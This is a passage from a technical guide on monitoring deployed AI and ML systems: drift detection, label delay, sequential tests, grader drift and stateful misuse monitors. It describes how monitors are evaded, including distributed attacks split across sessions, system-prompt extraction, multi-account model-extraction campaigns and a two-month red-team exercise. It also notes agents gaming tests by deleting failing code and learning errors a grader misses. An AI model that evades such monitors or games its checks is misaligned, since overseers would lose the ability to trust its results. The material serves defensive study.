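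Vela and colleagues also argue that this "AI aging" is distinct from drift in the data, because they chose datasets without abrupt changes and some models still failed. But the expected error of a fixed model depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. If its error rises and stays high, that distribution has almost certainly changed, even if a plot of the outcomes looks steady. Their results are better evidence that some models are much more sensitive than others to the same drift. An operator can test for this sensitivity before release by training each candidate model on a year of old data and measuring its error on every month since.

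Studies of medical models also find deterioration, though it is often modest. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews several. Models that predicted deaths in Maryland hospitals remained useful for more than a year and then declined gradually. For nine years, models that predicted kidney injury continued to rank patients well, but their predicted probabilities no longer matched how often injuries occurred. A hospital that treats everyone above a fixed predicted risk would then treat too many patients or too few.

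*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a model trained on intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model did worse on patients admitted from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 with sepsis than it had in its original period, and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 without.

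### The sepsis alert in Michigan

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused a widely used sepsis alert made by the software company Epic after nurses reported too many alerts. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, call the alerts spurious and explain that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis.

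Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts at Michigan and other hospitals. Between three weeks before each hospital system's first COVID-19 case and three weeks after, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Part of this rise came from a fall in the number of patients, from 10,159 to 6,634, after hospitals cancelled planned operations. If none of the missing patients would have caused an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have come from 14% of the remaining patients, but the number of daily alerts also rose, to 1,363.

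The extra alerts might have been correct, since COVID-19 patients were often very ill. Because Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, the counts can't show that the model had become worse. They do confirm what the nurses noticed and show that the alerts had become a much greater burden, which alone can justify a pause. An automatic count of alerts per patient could have given the hospital the same warning, but someone would still have had to decide whether to act on it.

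Epic later released a second version of its sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found an AUROC between 82% and 92%, with large differences between institutions and many false alarms. Each hospital therefore needs its own test. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a model silently at first, so that staff can check its predictions against actual outcomes before anyone relies on them.

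### What to do with a flagged case

When a detector flags an input, the system can abstain from answering. The operator must choose before release who or what will decide instead.

Passing the case to a person is the safest choice if enough staff are available. In the earlier example, the fraud filter flags about 1,090 payments a day, of which 90 are unusual. If the filter would have got half of those 90 wrong and staff get them all right, the reviews prevent 45 errors a day, or one for every 24 reviews. A stricter threshold might flag 100 ordinary payments and 60 unusual ones, preventing only 30 errors a day but needing about five reviews for each. The operator can choose between the two thresholds by comparing the cost of a review with the cost of an error. Too many flags also make reviewers careless, a concern known in hospitals as alert fatigue.

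A simpler rule suits decisions that can't wait for a person. The payment company might let flagged payments under $50 through and ask the customer to confirm larger ones by phone. The rule should not depend on the same training data as the filter, or it may fail on the same cases. If the rule refuses payments outright, the operator again can't learn how they would have turned out, so the rule should let a random share through too.

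A language model's input can be checked before the model writes anything. Barkley and colleagues' more elaborate detector took 5.4 milliseconds with Qwen3-4B, which is fast enough to be practical, and they propose using it to reject a request or send it to another system. The operator still has to test whether the other system handles unfamiliar requests better. An agent that encounters unfamiliar input halfway through a task should stop before its next irreversible action and leave its files in a state that lets a person take over.

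If the whole input stream has shifted, the system may flag far more cases than anyone can review. The operator then has to fall back on the simpler rule for all of them, narrow what the system is allowed to decide, or switch it off, as the Michigan hospital did.

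## Measuring accuracy after release

A new version of the fraud filter classifies 4.5 million payments in the 45 days before its operator learns whether the first payment was fraudulent. During that time, tests on inputs can show that payments have changed, but not whether the filter still classifies them correctly.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait for ground truth the blind period. It lasts months or years for insurance claims and can last years for clinical predictions. Banks also test new software slowly, so they may take six months or more to confirm a problem after its first sign.

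Some outcomes arrive before the last day, because some customers dispute a charge within a week. These early outcomes are a biased sample, since a dispute identifies a fraud at once while a genuine payment produces no report. The operator can correct for this by comparing payments of the same age. Suppose customers normally dispute 30 of each day's 100 missed frauds within ten days. If one day's payments produce 60 disputes in that time, the filter may be missing twice as many frauds, or customers may be noticing them sooner.

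The operator also has to choose which errors to count. Overall accuracy is not very informative, because a filter that passed every payment would be 99.5% accurate. The share of frauds missed and the share of blocked payments that were legitimate are more useful measures, though one can rise while the other falls.

### Faster measures and their blind spots

| Measure | When the result arrives | What it misses |
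|---|---|---|
| Delayed outcomes | After 45 days | Recent errors, and all errors on blocked payments |
| A random sample labelled by people | Within days | Rare errors, and errors that reviewers can't recognise |
| Fixed test cases inserted into live traffic | At once | Changes in the payments themselves |
| Complaints and staff overrides | Within hours or days | Errors that nobody notices or reports |

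A frozen filter should always give the same answers to fixed test cases. If the answers change, the fault is probably outside the filter, for example in an update that sends it amounts in cents instead of dollars. Fixed cases are more informative when another company runs the model and may replace it without notice. Guan and colleagues cite a study that gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions again several months later, and it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of those changes may have been due to chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently on the same day, so an operator should measure same-day variation first. Like the trusted set used against poisoning, the test cases must be kept up to date and excluded from the training data.

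How often staff override a system's decisions depends on how carefully they check as well as on how accurate the system is. If staff reverse 5% of decisions in January and 2% in June, the system may have improved or the staff may be checking less carefully. The operator can find out which by planting a few wrong decisions and counting how many the staff catch, as long as it stops those decisions from taking effect.

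Combining several indirect measures helps detect only some kinds of drift. Solozobov proposed seven kinds of measure, including shifts in the filter's scores and disagreement between models, and tested three of them on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial drift. The combined monitor detected the drift every time the inputs changed, but never when only the relation between inputs and fraud changed, which is called concept drift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that testing for concept drift requires labels from after release, which take time and money to collect.

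Solozobov notes that the US Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk and the EU's AI Act both require continued monitoring, but neither specifies what evidence is adequate while outcomes are still unknown.

### How many cases to label

Suppose an agent does 50 tasks a day and has long failed at 2% of them. To detect a rise from a known error rate p₀ to a higher rate p₁, the operator needs about

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

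labelled cases. The 1.96 sets a two-sided 5% level, which means a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a rise of this size.

| Old error rate | New error rate | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 480 |
| 2% | 3% | 1,750 |
| 2% | 2.5% | 6,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 36,000 |

Even if people check all the agent's work, labeling 1,750 tasks takes 35 days. If the operator also has to estimate the old rate from a sample, each of the two samples needs about 3,800 cases.

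The last row is close to the fraud filter's case, since about 0.1% of the payments it passes are frauds. Staff who reviewed 100 passed payments a day would need almost a year to detect a 50% rise in that rate. Disputes cover all 99,400 payments the filter passes each day, so one day's outcomes are enough to detect the same rise, though they arrive 45 days late. Staff time is better spent on blocked payments, where errors are common. If investigators judge the payments correctly, about 400 reviews, or four days' work, can detect a rise in the share of blocks that are wrongful from a third to two-fifths.

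### Checking every day without constant false alarms

An operator who runs a separate test each day at the 5% level will get about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) from a system that hasn't changed. Dividing the 5% among the 365 tests solves this, but each test then needs about 4,600 cases instead of 1,750 to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%.

Adding each day's cases to one growing sample doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a standard confidence bound with a 10% error rate. The bound kept to that rate when they checked it once, but when they rechecked it as the data grew to 1,000 cases, the chance of at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%.

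A sequential test stays valid however often the operator checks the results. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the error rate is still 2%. Each error multiplies the stake by 0.03/0.02, or 1.5, and each correct case multiplies it by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. If the error rate is 2%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the game is fair and the stake has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. An operator who raises an alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the test runs. If the error rate is 3% from the start, the stake takes roughly 1,400 cases on average to reach $20, though this varies a lot from run to run.

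Podkopaev and Ramdas's method doesn't require the operator to know the old error rate or guess the new one. It calculates an upper limit on the pre-release error rate and a lower limit on the average error rate since release, which holds at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. Labels can arrive late and in batches, and the data may change in any way.

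It also doesn't raise an alarm for harmless shifts. In a test on handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas blurred the images, drew zigzags over them or moved the digits, and set the tolerance at a 10% rise in error. Only moving the digits caused an alarm consistently, although a person would probably find it the mildest of the three changes.

An error rate averaged since release responds slowly to a later rise in errors. If a system errs 2% of the time for 300 days and then 4% of the time, the average takes another 300 days to reach 3%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least 1/δ steps. An operator who starts a test every day and wants at most one false alarm a year on average would set δ to 1/365.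 *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another version of change detection and shows that the expected delay gets shorter as the rise in error gets larger.

Later work tries to use fewer human labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label most cases and a few human labels to correct for its mistakes. Suppose the second model marks 5% of 10,000 answers as wrong. On another 500 answers, it marks 4.4% as wrong while people mark 3%. It overstates the error rate by 1.4 points, so the corrected estimate is 3.6%. If the 500 answers are a random sample, this estimate is right on average however poor the second model is, though a poor model makes it less precise.

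In most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, each step had one true label and 15 generated by a model. On images with increasing noise, the error passed the allowed limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A monitor with no true labels never raised an alarm during the test. For a language model answering questions, the error passed the limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the one using only true labels did so at about step 530. The improvement was modest in both tests, and the default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

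### Estimating accuracy without labels

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence, a method for estimating a model's error rate on unlabelled data. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 labelled cases wrong. The operator sets a confidence threshold, say 0.71, so that exactly 50 of the 1,000 cases fall below it. These needn't be the 50 the model got wrong. If 80 of the next 1,000 unlabelled cases fall below 0.71, the estimated error rate is 8%.

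The method assumes that the same threshold still matches the error rate after the data change. This worked fairly well on standard sets of photographs with added noise or from a new source, where the better of its two versions missed the true accuracy by about 1 to 5 percentage points on average. When the photographs showed kinds of animals or objects absent from training but belonging to classes the model knew, it missed by about 7 to 18 points. Even a one-point miss is as large as a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%, so the method is better suited to finding large failures.

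Garg and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind works for every shift, because the same change in inputs can accompany different changes in the answers. Suppose half the payments in a queue are fraudulent, and 90% of the frauds and 30% of the genuine payments are foreign. A rule that blocks all foreign payments is wrong 20% of the time. Next month, the foreign share rises from 60% to 78%. If foreign and domestic payments are each as likely to be fraudulent as before (covariate shift), the error rate rises to 22%. If fraud has become more common but frauds and genuine payments are each as likely to be foreign as before (label shift), the error rate falls to 14%. The inputs are identical in both cases, so the operator can't tell from them whether the rule has become better or worse.

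Recent work has improved the estimates without removing the need for such assumptions. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each class. Across three image tasks and 197 kinds of shift, this reduced the average error of thresholded confidence from 4.38 to 3.50 points. When the test images came only from the two rarest classes, however, the class-by-class methods' accuracy estimates were still off by 21.7 points on average. Their estimates of sensitivity, the share of each class that the model recognises, were off by about 15 points on average across the three tasks. For the fraud filter, sensitivity is the share of frauds caught, and fraud is a very rare class.

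*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes much of the unreliability to methods that rely only on evidence from the model they are assessing. It adds a second, more general model for comparison. This may help when the first model is confidently wrong, but neither model can detect from unlabelled inputs that the correct answers have changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most research assumes a single source of change, whereas in practice the population may change at the same time as faults appear in the data.

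### When acting on a prediction hides its accuracy

A correct prediction can look wrong if someone acts on it. Suppose the hospital model that predicts returning patients flags 1,000 people, 400 of whom would return without extra care. It misses another 100 who do return. Nurses call the flagged patients and prevent half of the 400 returns. Only 20% of the flagged patients then return, compared with 40% without the calls. The share of returning patients that the model had flagged drops from 80% to 67%. Both percentages would fall further if the nurses prevented more returns.

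Running the model silently at first avoids this, but measures accuracy only at the start. To keep measuring, the hospital could leave a random tenth of the flagged patients without calls. About 40 of those 100 patients would return, giving an estimate of 40%, plus or minus about ten points. Calls would have prevented about 20 of those returns. Withholding calls may be acceptable when the hospital has too few nurses to call everyone, but withholding an intervention that saves lives is not.

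Alternatively, the hospital can use its records of who received care to estimate what would have happened without it. This works only if the records show why some patients got more care than others. If nurses called the patients who sounded worst on admission and nobody wrote that down, the estimate will be wrong. A hospital that can do neither should at least compare periods with similar care, and not treat a fall in measured accuracy as proof that the model needs replacing.

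### Scoring agents and checking their graders

Operators need to score both an agent's whole runs and its individual steps. Step scores show how often the agent goes wrong and how long it takes to recover, but an agent can take reasonable steps and still not finish the job. A successful result can also hide damage, as when a coding agent makes a test pass by deleting the part that failed. Graders should check the final state of the files or database rather than rely on the agent's own account. If the agent has memory, operators also have to plant facts in it and keep testing whether the agent can recall them.

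Steps in the same run tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. If each run has m steps and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the equivalent number of independent cases is the total number of steps divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. At m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, so the 1,000 steps in a day's 50 runs provide as much evidence as about 208 independent cases. Matching the evidence from 1,750 independent cases takes 420 runs.

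People can't read thousands of runs, so operators often use another language model as a grader. The grader's errors can look like the agent's. Suppose a grader catches 90% of failed runs and wrongly fails 2% of good ones. If the agent fails 2% of its runs, the grader reports a 3.8% failure rate. If the agent's failures rise to 3%, the reported rate rises to 4.6%. But if an update makes the grader wrongly fail 3% of good runs, the reported rate rises to 4.7% even though the agent still fails 2%.

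Grader drift can also hide a decline in the agent's accuracy. If the developer trains the agent on the grader's scores, the agent may come to make mostly errors that the grader misses, which lowers the grader's catch rate even though nobody has changed the grader. If the catch rate drops to 50% while the agent's true failure rate rises from 2% to 3%, the reported failure rate falls from 3.8% to 3.4%.

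To detect a change in the grader, the operator can fix its version, keep a few hundred runs with human verdicts, and have the grader mark them again regularly and before any update. Comparing the two sets of marks run by run takes fewer cases than comparing separate samples. Old runs can't show how the grader handles new kinds of error, so people also have to label a random sample of recent runs. The operator can then use that sample with Zhang and colleagues' correction to adjust for the grader's errors as they change.

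## Recognising probing in the logs

Probes usually make up too little of a system's traffic to change its measured accuracy, but each one leaves a log entry. Suppose a thief with 30 stolen cards makes one small purchase on each to learn what the fraud filter passes. Each purchase looks ordinary, so a monitor that checks payments one at a time doesn't flag any of them. The pattern appears only when someone compares the 30 payments.

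Requests that are weak evidence of an attack on their own can be strong evidence when linked to the same person. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. One such request raises the odds to only about 2 in 10,000. Twenty from the same person, if each is independent evidence, multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, to roughly 100 to 1 in favour of an attacker. If the requests come from 20 unlinked accounts, the odds for each account stay at 2 in 10,000. The calculation for linked requests overstates the evidence, because honest users also make similar requests in series, as a security engineer studying a vulnerability may well do.

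*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets, splitting the operation into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic later identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

### What a stateful monitor keeps

A stateful monitor evaluates a request together with earlier requests, across sessions or accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested this approach on harmful questions that attackers had split into several queries. Detectors that looked at one prompt at a time missed these attacks, while stateful defences showed promise. The table lists ways to link requests and, for each, honest behaviour that can produce the same link.

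| Link | What the monitor stores | Honest behaviour that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Same account or session | The order of the requests | A user rephrases a question until the answer is useful |
| Similar content | A numerical summary of each request's meaning | Students work on the same homework |
| Timing | When each request arrived and when its answer finished | A company spreads its work over several accounts |
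| Shared goal | Excerpts from suspicious requests | A security team tests its own software |

Queries are easiest to link when they come from the same session. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. It links each query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough, then classifies the pattern of links. It caught 91% to 100% of attacks, depending on the attack and the legitimate traffic around it, with a false-alarm rate of at most 3.4%. It does not cover attackers who work together across accounts.

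Timing can link accounts without anyone reading the requests. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies campaigns that collect a model's answers through many accounts in order to train a rival model. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy always has one request running. Each account is busy 20% of the time, so the variance of its activity is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the accounts were independent, the variance of the number busy at once would be 40 × 0.16 = 6.4. Here that number is always eight, so its variance is zero. The ratio of the actual variance to the variance expected from independent accounts is near 1 for unrelated users and near 0 for accounts that take turns.

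Timing can show that accounts share software, but not their purpose. In one of Khilar's tests, the ratio was 1.11 for randomly chosen simulated users, 0.096 for a pool of accounts run by one program, and 0.097 for a legitimate company that shared its work among ten accounts. Timing is most useful after another alarm has identified part of a group. In logs from a real AI service with planted campaigns, Khilar started from a fifth of a group's accounts. Within 20 minutes, the method ranked a remaining member above an unrelated account 94% to 100% of the time for four kinds of group.

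With prompt injection, the account in the log usually belongs to the victim, so linking accounts doesn't identify the attacker. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping provenance records for the documents an agent retrieves. An operator can then look for a document that keeps appearing before safety violations, or one that dominates the search results in unrelated sessions.

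### How an alarm reaches a reviewer

Brown and colleagues' system first uses an ordinary monitor to give each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. It then compares the request's meaning with the centres of existing clusters of similar requests, and adds the request to the nearest cluster or starts a new one if none is close enough. This is much faster than comparing the request with every earlier one, and about 99% of traffic had negligible extra delay.

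The system keeps the most suspicious entries in each cluster. If a new request has a high score, or if the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a set limit, a language model reads the entries together and decides whether to refuse the request. For example, if the limit were 2, four related requests scoring 0.55 each would trigger this review, even if none would alone.

In the paper, the reviewer is a language model. A person is too slow to decide whether an agent may take its next step, but can decide later what happens to the account. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes this later stage. Investigators review what the company's detection tools and other sources flag, identify who is responsible where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts.

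### The main experiment

Brown and colleagues built an attack in which a weak model split hard security exercises across separate sessions with a stronger model. The weak model solved none of the exercises alone and 37% to 40% with the stronger model's help, although no single session showed the full task. At a modest false-alarm rate, a standard monitor caught only 20% of these attacks, but it caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation.

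The researchers then hid 50 such attacks among ordinary conversations, mostly with coding agents, and repeated the test with five different samples of those conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Honest conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Honest conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
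| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor caught more attacks than the standard monitor at similar false-alarm rates, and caught them earlier. At a more sensitive setting, with 100 honest conversations per harmful one, it caught 85% of attacks but refused something in 4.3% of honest conversations. The standard monitor had to disrupt 9% of honest conversations to catch as many.

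Even the lower rate of 1.47% would be hard to accept, since it means a wrongful refusal in about 400 of 27,200 honest conversations. If refusals are independent, an honest user who has 30 conversations a month has a 36% chance of at least one that month. A real service might refuse less often, because the test policy was deliberately strict and banned security exercises that many services would allow. But harmful conversations are much rarer in real traffic than one in 100, and the stateful monitor's advantage narrowed as honest traffic grew.

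### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They made over 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They could see the monitor's suspicion scores and how it grouped their requests, which an outside attacker normally can't see.

The exercise exposed two failures. Parts of one attack could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, so Brown and colleagues had the monitor consult a set of related clusters instead of one. Ambiguous entries also stayed in a cluster for too long, causing many false alarms that harmed honest users. The final version removes duplicates and passes only the most suspicious entries to the reviewing model.

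The monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which testers tried to mislead the reviewing model, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. With only 29 sessions, the true miss rate for split tasks could still be almost 10%. The monitor also changed during the exercise, so these rates don't describe a single version.

The testers' repeated attempts at ordinary jailbreaks were also recognisable, because they reused variations of the same attack under different names. As related evidence built up across sessions, the monitor flagged more requests, but within a single conversation the flagging rate stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens. Keeping a history therefore helps against persistent attackers in general, though Brown and colleagues say it doesn't solve the problem of distributed attacks.

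### When a group leaves no usable signal

Requests meant to train a rival model can be harmless individually and as a group, whereas each part of a cyberattack may look slightly suspicious. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) asked whether a provider can find such a training campaign from the requests alone, when payment and network records don't connect the accounts. Khilar planted campaigns of 50 accounts in public chat logs, fixed the method in advance, and tested it on 17 later weeks of data.

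The monitors looked for accounts whose topics were unusually coordinated. They caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of those weeks, with false alarms about 2% of the time. In earlier tests, monitors that looked at one account at a time caught almost none.

But honest users coordinate as well. They share homework, follow the news and run the same company scripts. A campaign is visible only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive honest group that week, a limit that Khilar calls the benign-coordination barrier. Suppose honest groups that behave exactly like the campaign appear in a share π of weeks. No test with a false-alarm rate of α can then detect the campaign more often than

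α / π

With α = 1%, the limit is 20% if such groups appear in one week in 20, and 2% if they appear every other week. If they appear every week, the test does no better than raising alarms at random. Joint behaviour therefore cannot be used to detect a campaign whose requests follow the same pattern as those of honest users, for instance because honest people wrote them.

Even if a campaign changes the scores only slightly, the provider may still detect it by collecting scores for longer. If weekly scores are independent, the best test takes about ln(1/α)/D weeks on average, where α is the false-alarm probability and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between scores with and without a campaign. At α = 1%, that is about 5 weeks for D = 1 and 46 weeks for D = 0.1.

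The signal can also be too diluted to detect. In most tests, the planted accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was sensitive and had an acceptable false-alarm rate. At a large provider, 50 probing accounts among 100,000 would be a share of 0.05%.

An alarm also doesn't establish intent. When honest teams ran a standard set of maths questions from 3 or 10 accounts, one monitor flagged them in about 80% of weeks, as often as it flagged real extraction. When it detected an extraction campaign, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the attacker, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the attacker's accounts. Khilar recommends using such alarms to prompt human review. Investigators could then use timing or payment records to look for the attacker's other accounts.

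Monitoring may still reduce what attackers gain. Campaigns that no detector caught improved a small model's maths score by at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did. That result comes from one model and one test, and the whole study is a single-author preprint based on consumer chats. A provider's own traffic may be easier or harder to monitor. Attackers can also poison a monitor that learns what is normal from recent traffic, so Khilar advises keeping a fixed copy of older reference data.

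### Why most flagged accounts are honest

Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers. Its monitor flags 90% of attackers and 1% of honest users. It will flag 90 attackers and 9,999 honest users, so only 0.9% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers. At ten minutes per account, reviewing all 10,089 would take one person about 42 working weeks.

For half of the flagged accounts to belong to attackers, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one honest user in 11,000. Khilar's timing paper quotes a provider's claim that its classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1%. At 0.1%, the invented service would still flag about 1,000 honest users along with 90 attackers.

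Adding a second check can help more than slightly improving the first. If the second check also catches 90% of attackers and flags 1% of honest users, and its errors are independent of the first check's, then both checks flag 81 attackers and about 100 honest users. Attackers make up 45% of these accounts, and reviewing them all takes 30 hours. However, the second check misses nine attackers that the first one caught.

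Independence between the two checks matters a great deal, because a security researcher whose questions trigger the first check may well trigger a second one that examines the same questions. If the second check flags 20% of the honest users who reach it, about 2,000 of them remain flagged, and attackers make up only 4% of the users flagged by both checks. It therefore helps to base the second check on different evidence, such as payment records if the first check examined content.

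The share of attackers also depends on the kind of abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in campaigns by three companies. Over one year, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, though that count covers only known cases. If the invented service had 5,000 attackers instead of 100, attackers would make up 31% of the list produced by the same first check. The operator should estimate the share separately for each threat.

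### Choosing a response

A response to flagged accounts is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes honest users. If it prevents harm b per attacker and causes harm c per honest user, it is worthwhile when the share of attackers among flagged accounts exceeds c/(b + c). The amounts in the table are invented.

| Response | Cost to an honest user (c) | Harm prevented per attacker (b) | Smallest share of attackers that justifies it |
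|---|---|---|---|
| Slower service | $1 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| Identity check | $10 | $5,000 | 0.2% |
| Narrower permissions | $50 | $4,000 | 1.2% |
| Suspension | $500 | $8,000 | 5.9% |

After the first check, when 0.9% of flagged accounts belong to attackers, the operator could slow the flagged accounts down or ask for identification. After the weaker second check, when 4% belong to attackers, it could also restrict their permissions, for example by letting an agent read files but not send email. Suspension is justified only after the independent second check.

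The average effect on honest users can hide serious harm to some of them. Slower service is a minor nuisance in chat but may break a company's automated work. An identity check excludes people who lack the right documents or have good reason to stay anonymous, and it gives the operator more personal data to protect. Security researchers may trigger the same alarm every month. The operator should therefore track how often each group of honest users is affected and let people contest decisions.

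Khilar proposes gathering evidence by slowing a flagged group of accounts during randomly chosen periods and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged legitimate teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time. The test is also slow, since twelve weekly periods take almost three months.

### What an attacker learns from a block

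An attacker learns a little more about where the boundary lies from each visible refusal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a company that sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. In another case, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

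Anthropic tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against all the accounts instead of banning them one at a time. Delaying a ban gives investigators time to find the rest of a group, but the attack continues in the meantime. An operator can block irreversible actions immediately and suspend the accounts once it has traced the group. It can also give less detail about why it refused a request, though this leaves honest users unsure what to change or how to appeal. The blocked requests may later help retrain the system.

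### How long to keep the logs

A stateful monitor can't link a request to one that the operator has already deleted. If a campaign takes 46 weeks to detect, 30 days of logs will not be enough unless the monitor keeps evidence from older requests. This evidence doesn't have to include the full text, since a sequential test can store a running score and a timing test needs only account numbers and times. The operator can delete ordinary conversations after a short period, keep flagged excerpts longer, and keep scores longest. But if the operator later discovers a new kind of attack, it can't search deleted text for earlier cases.

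Providers have their own reasons to want long retention. In its account of biological misuse, Anthropic argues that retained data are necessary to identify misuse that classifiers can't judge from a single exchange. The same report illustrates the privacy risk by describing how other AI companies forwarded their customers' conversations to Claude, including names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people. Many of those people probably didn't know that Anthropic was receiving their requests.

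Pooling everyone's requests creates further risks. Khilar warns that monitoring a whole population can open side channels that may let an outsider infer something about other users. When a monitor compares two accounts, the explanation one user receives must not reveal what the other wrote. Only the people who investigate alarms should have access to the pooled logs, and the operator should record each search they make.

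Deleting logs can also harm a user who was wrongly suspended, because the logs may contain the evidence that would clear them. An operator that suspends a user should keep the relevant records until the appeal period ends, even if it deletes other users' records sooner.

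## Deciding when and how to retrain

Retraining can't fix every fall in accuracy, and sometimes it makes the problem worse. Suppose that after a software update, the fraud filter starts receiving amounts in cents instead of dollars. If the operator retrains on these data, the new version will work only as long as the fault lasts. Once someone repairs the feed, every payment will look a hundred times smaller than those in the training data.

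### Finding the cause

| Cause | Typical sign | First response | Whether to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken data feed | One feature changes at a precise time, often after a software update | Repair the feed | No, and keep the faulty records out of later training |
| Passing disturbance | The change coincides with an event that will end, such as a sale or a strike | Adjust thresholds or add staff for a while | Usually not |
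| Lasting shift | Errors stay high for weeks across many accounts | Recalibrate or add a rule | Yes, once enough outcomes are known |
| Attack | Errors concentrate in a few accounts, merchants or documents | Block the attack and trace its source | Yes, with verified examples |

Checking the feed first makes sense because it takes hours, while telling the other causes apart may take weeks. Label delay makes temporary disturbances especially hard to handle by retraining. If a disturbance lasts two weeks and outcomes take 45 days to arrive, the first outcomes come a month after the disturbance has ended, so retraining on them would prepare the filter for conditions that no longer exist.

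An attack can look like a lasting shift in the data, and retraining on the attacker's data may be what the attacker wants. The operator should check where the new examples came from before using them. If the system's own decisions caused the shift, repeated retraining will settle on a stable model only under certain conditions.

### Cheaper repairs

Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities without changing how it ranks cases. It is enough when the ranking is still good, as with the hospital models whose probabilities drifted while they still ranked patients well by risk of kidney injury. Recalibration usually estimates only a few numbers, so it needs fewer labelled cases than retraining. It can't help if a model has started to rate fraudulent payments as safer than genuine ones.

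A rule suits a narrow change that the operator already understands. When the city's buses start charging by the ride, the operator can exempt the bus company's merchant number the same day instead of waiting 45 days for outcomes. Each rule should have an expiry date, since old rules pile up and attackers learn to exploit them.

If an agent's errors come from a false entry in its memory, retraining the model will not remove the entry. The operator can rerun the failed task without it. If the error disappears, the operator can delete the entry and any later records that repeat it.

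The operator can also limit which cases the system decides. Payments from the ship's shop are too rare to provide many examples for retraining, so staff could handle them instead.

### The best interval for a fixed schedule

Suppose each retraining costs C, including labels, computing and tests. The filter causes no extra loss just after retraining, but its daily loss then grows by d every day. If the operator retrains every T days, the loss averages dT/2 a day and retraining costs C/T a day, so the average daily cost is

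C/T + dT/2

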